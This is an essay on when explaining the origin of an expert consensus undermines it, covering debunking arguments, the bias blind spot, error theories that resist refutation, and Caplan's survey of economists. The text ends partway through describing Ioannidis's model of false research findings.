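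The direction of the experts' error depends on what the institution rewards. Hanson expects medical advisers to recommend too much treatment, education experts too much schooling, and investment advisers too much active trading. The filter on published studies should make effects look larger and more certain than they are. The lack of a bonus for the Bank of Japan's governors predicts carelessness at most, and carelessness could just as easily have led them to create too much money as too little. To predict that they would create too little, we would need evidence of a lopsided incentive, such as the public blaming central bankers more for inflation than for slow growth.

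A predictable bias can make expert opinions that go against it more trustworthy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that surgeons favour operating because they are paid for it. They endorse an operation 90 percent of the time if it works and 60 percent of the time if it doesn't, so their endorsement is only 1.5 times as likely for an operation that works. But they reject an operation 10 percent of the time if it works and 40 percent of the time if it doesn't, so their rejection is four times as likely for one that doesn't work. Their fees could help explain why they endorsed a bad operation, but a dissenter who thinks they wrongly rejected a good one needs a different explanation.

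## When does explaining where a belief came from undermine it?

One possible explanation of why surgeons favour operations is that operations earn them money. A debunking argument concludes from this kind of explanation that the belief is poorly supported. Philosophers have mostly used such arguments against moral and religious beliefs, but they have the same structure when used against an expert consensus.

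The standard form, which Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, examines, has two premises and a conclusion:

- Causal premise: someone holds a belief because of some factor X.
- Epistemic premise: X does not track the truth about the subject.
- Conclusion: the belief is unjustified.

A way of forming beliefs tracks the truth if it would have produced a different belief had the facts been different. A thermometer stuck at 20 degrees doesn't track the temperature. Anyone who learns that the thermometer they were relying on is stuck loses their reason to think it is 20 degrees outside, though it may well be.

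### Evolution and morality

The best-known modern example is Street's *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006). People in most cultures think they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should repay kindness. Street explains this by natural selection, since ancestors with these leanings left more descendants. She thinks we inherit basic inclinations, like a chimpanzee's inclination to help another that has groomed it, rather than moral judgments themselves. These inclinations shape the judgments we later put into words. If we had evolved more like lions, we might see little wrong with a male killing another male's young.

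Street argues against realism about value, the view that some things are good or bad regardless of anyone's attitudes. If evolution shaped our judgments independently of such truths, relying on those judgments is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. We might get there, but only by luck. Careful reflection can't easily correct our judgments, because we test moral judgments against other moral judgments that have the same origin.

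A realist can deny the epistemic premise and say that evolution did track moral truth, because ancestors who grasped it did better, just as faster cheetahs did. Street thinks this is a poor scientific explanation. An inclination to help those who help us, like the reflex that pulls a hand off a hot surface, links a situation to a response that aids survival, and it would do so whether or not there were any moral truths. She finds it far-fetched that most of our moral judgments are mistaken, so she gives up realism instead.

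Kahane points out that debunkers of moral beliefs have to assume an objective truth that those beliefs could miss. That assumption is harmless when the question is how a virus spreads. He also warns that some philosophers use evolution to discredit particular moral beliefs and keep the rest, even though a parallel argument threatens all of them. A dissenter who dismisses climatologists because they depend on grants has a similar problem, since nearly all scientists depend on grants, including the ones whose work the dissenter trusts.

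### Motives and reasons

A critic might make a debunking argument that the infection-control specialists of March 2020 were unjustified in denying airborne spread, because their training led them to deny it and would have done so whatever the truth was.

The problem with the causal premise is that "because" covers reasons as well as motives. White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, gives the example of believing that Tom's new baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen. The memory partly causes his belief and is also his ground for it. A specialist's training is similar, since it consists partly of studies and cases. *Human altruism, evolution and moral philosophy* compares moral beliefs with mathematical ones. A purely scientific account of why competent mathematicians believe a theorem would be incomplete and misleading if it left out their grasp of the reasons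 for it.

Experts often have both evidence for a belief and a motive to hold it. A doctor may recommend a vaccine after reading good trials of it, for example, when her clinic also profits from selling it. The profit undermines her opinion only to the extent that she would have recommended the vaccine even if the trials had gone badly, and the profit alone doesn't show whether she would have.

People can also disagree about what causes a belief. In the comments on *Is my view contrarian?*, one reader argued that a standard belief deserves credit only if it is popular for reasons connected to its being correct. The reader thought American Christianity failed this test because people who question it lose status. Another commenter, who also rejected Christianity, asked whether most people would accept that account of why Christians believe. If they wouldn't, their disagreement is evidence against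 the account. One can try to explain away their disagreement too, but that "just shifts the dispute to another level."

The regress may be less serious with experts, because the people best placed to judge the causal story are often not the people whose belief is in dispute. A historian of medicine, for example, may know more than infection-control specialists do about how their field came to divide particles into droplets and aerosols, and may have no stake in the answer. A dissenter who gets the history from such a person has better grounds for it than one who worked it out alone during the argument.

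### Evidence of a mistake

A debunker who correctly identifies what caused a belief must still show that the cause makes the belief less trustworthy. Everyone's beliefs depend on upbringing and schooling, and if that were enough to discredit them, nobody could believe anything controversial. Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, tries to say which influences matter. She begins with the case Kelly quoted, in which Cohen worried that he accepted the analytic/synthetic distinction because he had chosen Oxford over Harvard.

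One response is that the origin of a belief never undermines it. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin suggested that people who learn that their background inclined them to a belief can "count it as a piece of luck" if their reasons are good. Vavova thinks this goes too far. If you learn that someone hypnotised you into believing that Portland is the capital of Maine, you should doubt it, even though the hypnosis has no bearing on which city is the capital.

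White's doubts are more moderate. He suspects that whatever force discoveries about a belief's origins have comes from other considerations, chiefly disagreement. Cohen, for example, knew that able philosophers with the same arguments had reached the opposite view. White imagines a case in which Harvard had no graduate students, but any it had would have rejected the analytic-synthetic distinction. He grants that Cohen should still worry, but argues that the plausible explanations of the worry lead back to disagreement. Vavova replies with the case of a dictator who has brainwashed the whole population. Nobody disagrees, but a citizen who discovers the brainwashing has every reason to doubt what the dictator taught.

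Vavova seems right about this, and it matters for expert consensus. The case for distrusting a consensus is strongest when one factor would have made everyone agree whether or not the belief was true. But if a belief's causal history counted only as a sign of disagreement, we could learn little from it about a field whose members all agree.

Vavova's own account starts from an imagined experiment. You watch a short video, read some data on pet therapy for elderly patients and become convinced that it works. Then you get an email saying that the video contained subliminal cues for half the participants, and that everyone who saw the cues found the data compelling. You don't know which half you were in. Vavova thinks you should become less confident, and that you can't reassure yourself by recalling how good the data looked. The experimenter also knows that she would have believed something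 different if she had seen the cues, but she needn't become less confident, because she has no evidence that she saw them.

Vavova concludes that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken about it. "Independent" means much the same as in Christensen's principle, and "mistaken" covers being unreliable or irrational as well as being wrong. The bare possibility of error isn't enough. For example, you might be a brain in a vat, but you would have a new reason to worry if a friend confessed to having tossed a coin yesterday to decide whether to make you one.

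An influence can also improve a belief. In her 2010 thesis, *Rational Humility and Other Epistemic Killjoys*, Vavova imagines priming that suppresses a common fallacy. In that case, the people who weren't primed are the ones who should worry about their beliefs. So a dissenter can't undermine the experts' view just by showing that they would have thought differently with a different education, since most of them would also think differently if they had never studied the subject.

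Cohen's own case is more worrying. He regarded Oxford and Harvard as equally good at training philosophers, and he had no independent reason to change his mind. If there is a fact of the matter about the distinction, at least one of the schools was misleading its students. When a field has only one tradition of training, a dissenter can't make this comparison and needs other evidence that the training is misleading. Such evidence existed in 2020, because aerosol specialists, who had learned about airborne particles separately, did not share the medical specialists' assumptions about them.

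Vavova's standard is also harder to meet than the one some debunkers use. In *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking*, Vavova describes them as arguing that we have no reason to think evolution would track moral truth. Vavova's standard requires a reason to think our beliefs are mistaken. The argument that nothing guarantees that grant committees reward the truth is of the weaker kind, and it applies to every field that has grant committees.

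Some discoveries fall in between. In *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, Yarandi discusses "gray cases", in which learning about an influence on a belief is worrying but doesn't justify giving up the belief. Yarandi thinks it can still give a person reason to address the worry. A specialist who learns that the droplet rule has a doubtful history, for example, might have reason to reread the original studies before the next set of guidelines.

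### Bulverism and the genetic fallacy

The writer C. S. Lewis complained in the 1940s that people had stopped arguing about whether their opponents were wrong and instead went straight to explaining why. He called the habit "Bulverism", after an imaginary founder, Ezekiel Bulver. As a small boy, Bulver hears his father argue that two sides of a triangle add up to more than the third. His mother answers that he only says so because he is a man, and Bulver decides that you don't need to refute people to argue with them. Lewis insisted on showing that a belief is wrong before explaining why someone holds it. If a man believes that he has a large bank balance, others have to check his sums to find out whether this is wishful thinking. It is worth looking to his psychology for what misled him only if the sums are wrong.

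Rejecting a claim only because of where it came from is called the genetic fallacy. Jong and Visala, in *Evolutionary debunking arguments against theism, reconsidered*, ask whether debunking arguments always commit it, since making one seems to involve confusing how people arrived at a belief with what justifies it. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake seizing its own tail. Chemists accept the structure because of experiments, so its origin in a daydream is no reason to reject it.

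A belief's origin matters when the believer's word is itself the evidence. Bulver's father offered a proof, which Bulver's mother could check. A juror can't check what a witness saw and has to rely on the witness, so a bribe matters even if nobody has shown that the testimony is false. A layperson usually relies on an expert consensus in the same way. Lewis's order is therefore right for expert arguments that the dissenter can assess, but too strict for the mere fact that the experts agree. Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, notes how often people reject what others tell them by attributing biases to them, a habit that has its own problems.

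Legitimate debunking removes support for a belief but doesn't show that the belief is false. Similarly, a consensus that is certainly distorted is no evidence against what the experts believe. A participant who learns that she was primed should return to whatever she thought of pet therapy before she saw the data, but being primed gives her no reason to think that the therapy fails.

The cause of a belief counts against it only if it produces the belief more often when the belief is false than when it is true. Jong and Visala consider arguments that religious belief comes from a process like this. Suppose, for example, that banks announce that they are sound in 90 percent of cases when they are about to fail, but in only 30 percent when they are fine. The announcement is then evidence of failure, because it is three times as likely from a failing bank as from a sound one. Few of the usual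 explanations of expert error describe such a cause. Grants, fees and old textbooks may lead specialists to say the same thing whether or not it is true, but they rarely make specialists more likely to say it when it is false.

### Does error need more explaining than truth?

When a field turns out to be mistaken, people ask what went wrong, but they seldom look beyond the evidence to explain why biologists came to believe in evolution. The philosopher Larry Laudan defended a version of this asymmetry in *Progress and Its Problems* (1977). He argued that if a belief was reasonable given what its holders knew, their reasons explain it. Historians should look for social causes, such as class interest or professional loyalty, only when those reasons fall short.

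Laudan distinguishes rational from irrational beliefs, not true from false ones, and experts can hold a false belief rationally. Specialists who believed the 3SUM hypothesis had a good reason, since nobody had found a much faster method. That reason explains their error without appeal to anything disreputable. Experts may therefore be wrong without having been biased, and a dissenter who finds no bias has only limited evidence that they are right.

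The sociologist David Bloor rejected the asymmetry in *Knowledge and Social Imagery* (1976). His symmetry principle holds that the same types of cause should explain true and false beliefs, and rational and irrational ones. Physicists who accepted a correct theory, for example, also had teachers, careers and rivals. Critics object that this makes evidence look unimportant, although Bloor allowed that experience of the world is among the causes of belief. Even for those who don't accept his whole programme, it poses a problem for debunkers. If every consensus has social causes, finding some behind a particular consensus doesn't help show whether it is mistaken. A debunker has to show that these causes would have produced the same consensus whatever the evidence was.

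Karl Popper gave a different argument against the asymmetry in a 1960 lecture, "On the Sources of Knowledge and of Ignorance". He criticised the doctrine that truth is manifest, meaning that anyone who looks at it honestly will recognise it. People who believe this find error puzzling and blame it on prejudice or on powerful people who conspire to keep others ignorant. Popper thought that truth is often hard to find and that error is common, so people can be ignorant without anyone conspiring to keep them that way.

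How much an error needs explaining seems to depend on how surprising it is. Something odd must have happened if twenty accountants all get a simple sum wrong, but not if they all fail to predict next year's exchange rate. A dissenter who says the right answer is obvious therefore has the most to explain, because hundreds of trained people shouldn't miss an obvious answer. A dissenter who says the question is hard has less to explain, but should also be less sure of having answered it.

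### Where starting beliefs come from

Dissenters' beliefs have causes, just as experts' beliefs do. In *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, Hanson (2006) considers what a person must think about the causes of both. In the standard model of a rational agent, a person's beliefs depend on their information and their prior, which is the set of probabilities they assign before receiving any information. Two people with the same information can then disagree only if their priors differ. Many economists have treated such differences as beyond criticism.

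Hanson objects that priors come from somewhere. If you learned that your conviction that fleas sing was the result of an experiment on your brain, it might well be irrational to keep it. To make this precise, he imagines each person at an earlier stage, before they know which prior they or anyone else will get. Their beliefs at that stage are a "pre-prior", q, which can differ from person to person. Hanson's condition, called pre-rationality, is that for any event E,

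q(E, given that the people involved receive priors p₁, p₂, …) = pᵢ(E),

where pᵢ is the person's own prior. In other words, people should be able to regard their prior as what they would have concluded from learning how nature handed out the priors.

Two sisters have the same information about a new business, but a gene for optimism gives one a prior of 0.7 that it will succeed, and a gene for pessimism gives the other a prior of 0.3. By Hanson's condition, the optimist must think that success has a probability of 0.7 if the genes were assigned as they were, and 0.3 if they were swapped. But if a lottery unrelated to the business assigned the genes, the probability of success must be the same in both cases. So she can't consistently believe that such a lottery assigned the genes and keep her prior of 0.7. To keep it, she would have to believe that she tended to get the optimism gene when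 optimism was warranted, and that, once she knows her own prior, her sister's gives her no further information about the business.

People who agree closely enough about where their priors came from must therefore have the same priors. In a later blog post, *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, Hanson writes that someone with a different prior has to believe "my prior had special origins". Ordinary genetic inheritance doesn't support that belief, and he thinks the usual accounts of cultural inheritance give it little support.

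The result applies to a dissenter who has read the same papers as the experts and finds a different conclusion more natural. On Hanson's account, it is not enough for this dissenter to explain how the experts acquired their leanings. The dissenter also needs grounds for thinking that his or her own leanings arose in a way more closely connected to the truth. The result doesn't apply to people who disagree because they have different information. For example, an aerosol scientist with measurements that the specialists lacked did not need to claim a better prior.

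*Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* discusses Wei Dai's objection to requiring pre-rationality. He imagines a programmer tossing a coin to decide whether a robot will believe that coins land heads two thirds of the time or one third. To satisfy Hanson's condition, the robot would have to think that the programmer's toss was connected to how other coins behave, which is absurd. Yet the robot can keep its belief without breaking any law of probability. The post agrees with Hanson that something is wrong with a robot that knows where its belief came from and keeps it unchanged. But it also agrees with Wei Dai that Hanson doesn't say what the robot should believe instead, and it questions whether a condition about pre-priors can bind real people, who never had any. Hanson replied in the comments that he was proposing one constraint on rational belief, and that finding a full method for becoming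 rational from any starting point is too hard to do all at once.

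## Why are error theories so easy to invent and so hard to refute?

Under Hanson's condition, dissenters need grounds to think that their own leanings are better connected to the truth than the experts' are. Most people already believe something like this about themselves, without having looked into it. Psychologists call the tendency to see bias more readily in others than in oneself the bias blind spot.

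### The original experiments

The term "bias blind spot" comes from Pronin, Lin and Ross's 2002 paper, *The Bias Blind Spot*. They asked 24 Stanford students to read descriptions of eight biases, such as taking credit for success while blaming failure on circumstances. On a scale from 1 to 9, the students rated the average American's susceptibility at 6.75 and their own at 5.31. That gap is about 1.7 times the standard deviation of the individual students' gaps. Stanford students may well reason better than the average American, so 30 students in the following year's class compared themselves with their classmates instead. They rated their classmates at 5.85 and themselves at 5.05, a smaller gap of about 0.9 standard deviations, which was statistically significant for only four of the eight biases. At San Francisco airport, 76 travellers also thought they were less biased than their fellow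 passengers, by about 0.4 standard deviations.

Telling people about a bias did little to make them see it in themselves. In another experiment, 91 students compared themselves with the average Stanford student on traits such as dependability and selfishness, and 79 rated themselves better than average. They then read that 70 to 80 percent of people do this. Only 19 of the 79 conceded that an objective measure would be less flattering, although at most about 46 of the 79 favorable self-ratings could have been right.

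The experiment closest to a real dispute used 20 pairs of strangers, who took a bogus test of social intelligence. The experimenter randomly gave one member of each pair a high score and the other a low score. In 15 pairs, the high scorer thought the test more valid than the low scorer did. People in those pairs then rated, from 1 to 7, how much each person's score had influenced their opinion of the test. On average, they rated the influence at 4.30 for their partner and 3.57 for themselves, though their answers to a differently worded question showed no reliable difference. Nearly all of the gap came from the high scorers, who gave their partners 5.00 and themselves 3.67. Fifteen pairs are too few for a firm conclusion. But experts have generally done well by their field's own tests and dissenters often haven't, so if the pattern is general, experts may be especially quick to attribute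 dissent to resentment over doing badly.

Other researchers have since repeated the student surveys and the trait experiment in the United States and Hong Kong, but not the experiment with pairs. Their largest sample had 621 participants. People again rated themselves as less biased than others, and few conceded that their self-ratings were too generous. One result did not replicate. Pronin and colleagues had found no gap between self-ratings and ratings of others for failings that people easily notice in themselves, such as procrastination. They took this as a sign that the blind spot arises for failings people can't detect by introspection. The larger samples showed a gap for the easily noticed failings too, but a smaller one.

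### Why disagreement looks like bias

Pronin (2007) identifies two sources of the bias blind spot besides a general wish to think well of oneself. First, people look for their own biases by introspection, although most biases operate unconsciously. Second, people believe that their perceptions simply reflect reality, which psychologists call naive realism. People who think this way expect anyone who is informed and fair-minded to agree with them. When someone disagrees, they wonder what that person has missed, and if the person seems well informed, they conclude that the person is biased. *Objectivity in the Eye of the Beholder*, by Pronin, Gilovich and Ross, also traces the blind spot partly to the fact that other people's judgments sometimes differ from one's own.

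A naive realist who disagrees with specialists will therefore arrive at an error theory almost at once, because specialists are rarely uninformed. The disagreement alone is enough to produce the theory, though the naive realist may feel they have discovered something about the specialists.

Ballantyne cites an experiment in which American and Canadian students judged the US president's decision to invade Iraq. Those who disagreed with the decision attributed more self-interest to the president than those who agreed. Naive realism predicts this, but students' existing distrust of the president's motives could also have given them a reason to oppose the war.

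### Are more able people less prone to it?

In *Bias Blind Spot* (2015), Scopelliti, Morewedge and colleagues surveyed 661 Americans about fourteen biases. About 85 percent showed a blind spot, meaning they saw themselves as less biased than other people, and only one person reliably showed the reverse. Blind spots were slightly smaller in people who did better on a test of cognitive reflection (a correlation of −0.23) and slightly larger in people who enjoy hard thinking (0.16). General decision-making skill had little or no correlation with the size of the blind spot. People with larger blind spots were also more likely to ignore advice.

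Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2022), in *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot*, compared three explanations for the blind spot in experiments with 653 and 404 participants. They found blind spots of 0.45 and 0.40 standard deviations. In both experiments, people who scored higher on a test of cognitive ability had slightly larger blind spots, with a correlation of 0.20.

Mandel and colleagues rejected the explanation that these people are right and really are less biased. The more able participants in the second experiment did fall for three of the six biases less often, but this didn't account for the size of their blind spots. The researchers also found only weak support for the idea that people judge themselves by introspection and others by behaviour. A measure of this habit explained about 1 percent of the variation in the blind spot.

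The explanation that did best is that participants read in the questionnaire that people in general show some bias, and naturally repeat this when they rate the average person. The description implies nothing about the participant in particular. As this account predicts, 74 percent of participants in the first experiment rated the average respondent above the middle of the scale, while only 50 percent rated themselves above it, and self-ratings varied more.

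These patterns are consistent with the account but don't rule out others, because the experimenters didn't vary what they told participants about people in general. The account fits the bogus intelligence test less well, since those students were judging one particular partner. Still, the size of the blind spot depends on how researchers measure it. Scopelliti and colleagues found a gap of 1.48 points on a seven-point scale when people compared themselves with the average American. Mandel and colleagues used the same fourteen biases and the same scale, and found a gap of 0.53 points when people compared themselves with the average survey respondent.

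The questionnaires may therefore exaggerate the blind spot, but they give an intelligent dissenter no reason to feel exempt from it.

### Four ways to support a charge of bias

Ballantyne asks what would entitle someone to discount an opponent as biased. In what he calls debunking reasoning, we start from the premise that a person is biased about a claim and conclude that we have reason to put less confidence in that person's report about it. A biased person, in his sense, tends to form inaccurate or unreasonable opinions on the matter but can still be right. The step from premise to conclusion is fairly easy, so he concentrates on four strategies for supporting the premise.

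Ballantyne rejects dogmatic dismissal, which adds a charge of bias to the circular argument that Christensen's independence principle rules out. Someone who dismisses an opponent this way reasons that she must be wrong, and that since she is equally well informed and able and hasn't merely slipped, she must be biased.

A better ground for suspecting bias is that someone doesn't respond to compelling evidence. The philosopher Peter van Inwagen gives the example of clever members of the Flat Earth Society who know about the photographs from space. If someone has evidence that allows only one reasonable conclusion and still won't draw it, bias may be the best explanation. Ballantyne accepts this but thinks few of the disputes people care about involve such strong evidence. The argument is especially awkward to make against a consensus, because the dissenter has to claim that hundreds of specialists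 are as unresponsive to evidence as flat-earthers.

More often, people point to a biasing factor, as Christensen's listener did on learning that the man beside him at the music contest was Aksel's father. Ballantyne supposes that the father is also a professional judge of such contests, specially trained to avoid favouritism. Fatherhood alone would then no longer justify dismissing him. To dismiss someone as biased, one needs reason to think that the factor biases judgments of this kind and applies to this person, and one must know of no "enlightening" factor that counteracts it.

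People are often poor judges of these things. They sometimes expect others to be more biased than they are, and they tend to explain other people's behaviour by character when circumstances explain it better. They also seldom look for enlightening factors, so Ballantyne suggests requiring an adequate search for them. For example, a dissenter who points to a field's funding should also ask whether rival laboratories or blinded trials keep the funding from affecting the results. Even a well-supported factor may apply equally to the person who raises it, in which case the strategy "will explode in our hands".

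Self-exculpation works in the opposite direction, inferring the other person's bias from one's own lack of it. The philosopher Richard Fumerton admits that he risks sounding like "a bit of a jerk" when he writes that he has more self-knowledge than a great many academics, and that this gives him a more neutral view of philosophy and politics. If bias has led one side into a mistake, and it isn't his side, it must be the other.

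Ballantyne answers with the case of a pilot, Earhart, who is working out how much fuel she has left while flying above 10,000 feet. Pilots of small aircraft at that height often suffer from hypoxia, a lack of oxygen that impairs their reasoning while they feel clear-headed. She can't rule it out by rechecking her sums. She needs something the altitude doesn't affect, such as an oxygen detector. He also recounts a test in which two scientists sat in a low-pressure chamber. Onlookers saw that they had turned blue and were shaking, and let the air back in. The scientists wrote indignantly in their notes that "some bastard has turned tap".

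Someone who knows about the blind spot is in Earhart's position, but has no good equivalent of the oxygen detector. Psychologists who study how to correct for bias are pessimistic even about their own ability to do it. One technique they recommend is arguing against one's first judgment, but people who try hard to do this sometimes end up more convinced that they were right.

Ballantyne concludes that debunking is justified less often than people think, and that they should hold their controversial views with less confidence. He doesn't dispute the easy cases, such as Aksel's father, or climate researchers with a large financial incentive from the oil industry. Doubts about the blind-spot questionnaires have a limited effect on his argument, because the comparison with the pilot requires only that introspection is bad at detecting bias. That can be true even if people don't think they are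 better than everyone else.

### How a theory becomes immune to evidence

A person accused of bias can do little to disprove it. One of Ballantyne's examples is the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who argued about politics at length with his colleague Robert Nozick without reaching agreement. Putnam decided that a "complex of emotions and judgments" kept Nozick from a certain kind of sensitivity. Nozick could hardly have refuted this with a good argument, because the diagnosis already explained why he found such arguments good.

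An expert's sincere denial of bias doesn't help refute the charge either. Mandel and colleagues cite surveys in which forensic experts consider bias a problem among their peers but find much less of it in their own work. If biased and unbiased experts are equally likely to say they are unbiased, their saying so is no evidence either way.

With some error theories, the denial even counts as evidence for the theory. Popper described this in a 1953 lecture, later printed in *Conjectures and Refutations*, about the theories that excited him as a young man in Vienna. Marxists thought people rejected their theory because of class interest, and psychoanalysts thought people rejected theirs because of untreated repressions. In 1919 Popper told the psychologist Alfred Adler about a child's case that did not seem to fit Adler's theory of inferiority feelings. Adler at once explained it by the theory,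 though he had never seen the child, and cited his "thousandfold experience". Popper replied that he supposed Adler would now add this case to that experience.

*Immunizing Strategies and Epistemic Defense Mechanisms* (Boudry and Braeckman, 2011) distinguishes two ways a set of beliefs can escape refutation. An immunizing strategy is an argument that defenders bring in from outside the belief system. For example, when the world doesn't end on the date a sect predicted, its members might decide that it did end, in a spiritual sense. A defence mechanism is part of the belief system itself. Psychoanalysis has one, since the theory of repression predicts that people will resist psychoanalysis. Many conspiracy theories have one too, since they imply that missing evidence shows how well the conspirators hid it.

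An error theory can easily acquire a defence of this kind, because it is about the people best placed to criticise it. If it says that specialists can't assess a certain idea fairly, their criticism of the idea looks like further evidence that they can't. This defence can arise without anyone designing it, since people drop error theories whose clear predictions fail, and those that remain may tend to be the ones that can't fail.

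Counting every response as confirmation is a mistake in probability. Suppose a dissenter in 2020 was 60 percent confident that the WHO's specialists were too committed to the droplet theory to judge it fairly, and thought there was an 80 percent chance that they would answer criticism with hostility. If a hostile answer would raise the dissenter's confidence to 65 percent, then not getting one must lower it to 40 percent, because the two results, weighted by their probabilities, must average 60 percent (0.8 × 65 + 0.2 × 40). Someone who would have taken a hostile answer as defensiveness, silence as embarrassment and a polite reply as public relations therefore has no good reason to become more confident after any of them.

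In *Evidential Preemption* (2021), the philosopher Endre Begby describes how a speaker can pass this immunity on to an audience. The speaker makes a claim and warns listeners that they will hear misleading evidence or testimony against it. When the opposing testimony arrives, the listeners have already discounted it, and the speaker's prediction has come true.

Correctly predicting that specialists will object is very weak evidence that a speaker who contradicts a consensus is reliable, since they will object whether the speaker is a neglected genius or a crank. But listeners may not notice this. Suppose they think the speaker is equally likely to be reliable or unreliable, and that a reliable speaker's predictions come true 95 percent of the time and an unreliable speaker's only half the time. When the specialists object, these listeners will raise their trust in the speaker from 50 to about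 66 percent. They should have left it at 50, because both kinds of speaker were equally likely to get this prediction right.

Begby doesn't think preemption is always manipulative. A doctor who warns a patient about false claims on the internet is also preempting them, and the patient may well be better off for it. But the warning is only as reliable as the doctor's knowledge of those claims, and a patient who refuses on principle to look at them can't find out if the doctor is wrong.

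### When the experts really are biased

A dissenter can reasonably reply that a theory may be hard to refute and still be true. Some expert groups are biased, and these groups will deny it, produce plausible arguments and resent the accusation, just as the theory predicts. Popper similarly conceded that much of what Freud and Adler said was important and might one day become part of a testable psychology. Rejecting every error theory that the experts can't disprove would also be unfair to dissenters, because it would protect the fields whose biases are hardest to detect.

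The reply is correct, but it helps the dissenter less than it seems to. An irrefutable theory is even weaker evidence of bias than the easily invented stories in the earlier worked example. It isn't evidence that the experts are unbiased either, so listeners should return to what they would have thought about such a field before hearing the theory.

The starting probability can still matter a good deal. If one in ten fields of a certain kind is seriously distorted, the weight of a consensus in the same worked example falls from 18 to 1 to about 6.7 to 1. Anyone may make that reduction without offering a theory about the particular experts. A dissenter who wants a larger reduction needs evidence that would have been unlikely to turn up in an undistorted field.

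The same standard applies when experts explain away their critics. Popper's psychoanalysts were the recognised authorities in their field, and they used their error theory against outsiders. A specialist who attributes a dissenter's objection to vanity or a love of attention may be right about the motive, but an outsider who can't check that explanation should give it no more weight than a dissenter's untested story about grants.

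## What makes an error theory credible?

A dissenter with a true explanation of the experts' error needs a way to distinguish it from untested ones. One way is to work out what else would be true if the explanation were right, and then check. In *Inadequate Equilibria*, Yudkowsky does this with the crude explanation that infants kept dying on the soybean-oil formula because their parents didn't really care. He proposes this explanation only to reject it.

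We can test the claim that indifferent parents were the cause as we would an error theory, though strictly it isn't one, since nobody's belief is in dispute. If the claim were true, few parents would have gone to great trouble to save their children. But when it was illegal to sell the fish-oil drug Omegaven across state lines, some parents drove for hours every month to get it from Boston Children's Hospital.

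The parents who drove may have been an unusually devoted minority, and Yudkowsky accepts that some parents don't bond closely with their babies. The share of parents who made the trip, among those who had heard of the drug, would be better evidence. He also thinks most people won't depart so far from their routine even to save their own lives, so a lack of such trips would have been only weak evidence of indifference. Still, the trips count against the idea that parents in general didn't care, and anyone could check for them without knowing which formula was better.

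A dissenter can also test an error theory on experts known to be right. Yudkowsky imagines a careless cynic who dismisses what physicists say about the Higgs boson because they belong to a broken academic system. The physicists did find the particle. If a theory would have discredited them as easily as the specialists in dispute, it can't be used to tell a sound field from an unsound one.

Yudkowsky adds that possible explanations for a failure compete, because there is only so much failure to explain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that either parental indifference or a legal barrier would be enough to keep a good drug from infants. Indifference has a 10 percent chance of being present and a legal barrier has a 30 percent chance, independently. Learning that infants aren't getting the drug raises the chance of indifference to 27 percent. Learning that the law bans interstate sales lowers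 it back to 10 percent, because the ban already accounts for the failure. Similarly, if someone calls the specialists corrupt, cowardly and badly trained, each charge that proves true makes the others less necessary to explain the specialists' error. Several things may still have gone wrong at once, as Yudkowsky thinks they usually do, but each needs its own evidence.

### Are economists' views a product of their wealth or politics?

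The economist Bryan Caplan ran a more systematic test of the common complaint that economists trust markets because they are well paid, have safe jobs or lean to the right. In the 1996 Survey of Americans and Economists on the Economy, interviewers asked 1,510 members of the public and 250 economists with PhDs the same 37 questions, along with questions about their income, job security, party and political outlook.

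Caplan's Cato Unbound essay *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2006) explains the idea behind the test. Anyone with a specific reason to doubt the experts' objectivity can adjust for it statistically and see whether the disagreement remains. For example, if high incomes explain what economists think, rich people who aren't economists should think the same.

Caplan (2001), in *What Makes People Think like Economists?*, compared the public's and economists' answers to whether a recent rise in gasoline prices had more to do with oil companies seeking higher profits or with supply and demand. About 27 percent of the public and 89 percent of the economists chose supply and demand or said both, a gap of 62 points. Caplan estimated that if everyone had the public's average income, job security, politics, education and other measured traits, the figures would have been 23 and 81 percent, a gap of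 58 points.

After these adjustments, being an economist still made a statistically significant difference on 31 of the survey's 37 questions. Income made a significant difference on only four, and on three of those the richer respondents were further from the economists. The results gave the critics more support on job security, since people who felt secure in their jobs were closer to the economists on 16 questions. Caplan estimates that self-interest and ideology together account for no more than a fifth of the disagreement.

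Economists differed from the public in the opposite direction from what conservative bias would produce. Conservatives were more likely than liberals to call high taxes a major reason the economy wasn't doing better, so if economists were conservative ideologues, they should have said so too. Only about 40 percent of them did, compared with 62 percent of otherwise similar members of the public. On average the economists also placed themselves slightly to the left of the public. Caplan (2002), in *Systematically Biased Beliefs About Economics*, found that adjusting for ideology and party made the disagreement slightly larger, if anything.

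Caplan acknowledges that the result may depend partly on which questions the interviewers asked. Using a different survey, *Economic Bias and Ideology* finds that conservatives are closer to economists on most subjects, though not on international economics. But this doesn't support the complaint, because economists aren't especially conservative. If conservatism brings people closer to economists' views, it is even more surprising that economists hold them.

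A more serious limitation is that the method can only test traits that economists share with some of the public, and nobody outside the profession has had an economist's training. The difference that remains after the adjustments could reflect knowledge or a doctrine that each generation of economists teaches the next, and the survey can't show which. Caplan thinks that once the two main charges of bias have failed, the critics have to offer a better one. That seems fair, although a critic who already has good reasons to reject a particular economic claim still has them, and has lost only an explanation of why economists believe it.

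Other critics dispute Caplan's explanation of the public's side of the disagreement. He thinks people hold false beliefs about economics because the beliefs are emotionally appealing and do the believer almost no harm. Jeffrey Friedman replied in Cato Unbound's *Irrationality, or Just Plain Ignorance?* (2006) that most people have probably never heard the arguments against their economic beliefs, and that open-minded, logical people would make the same mistakes in that position. The survey results fit both explanations. Econlib asks why Caplan calls the public's distance from economists a bias but has no name for his own distance from the average economist. Elster and Landemore (2008), in *Ideology and dystopia*, offer another error theory by accusing Caplan himself of biases in favour of markets and experts, but their accusation doesn't change the survey results.

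### How many published findings are false?

Caplan could show that a suspected cause was too weak to explain the disagreement. With a mathematical model, one can also ask how much error a given amount of bias would produce. Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, built such a model for medical research. It gives the share of positive findings, such as claims that a drug works or that a gene raises a risk, that are true. The share depends on four quantities:

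- R is the ratio of true to false hypotheses among those that researchers in the field test.
- 1 − β is a study's power, the chance that it detects an effect that is real.
- α is the chance that an unbiased study finds an effect that isn't real, usually 0.05.
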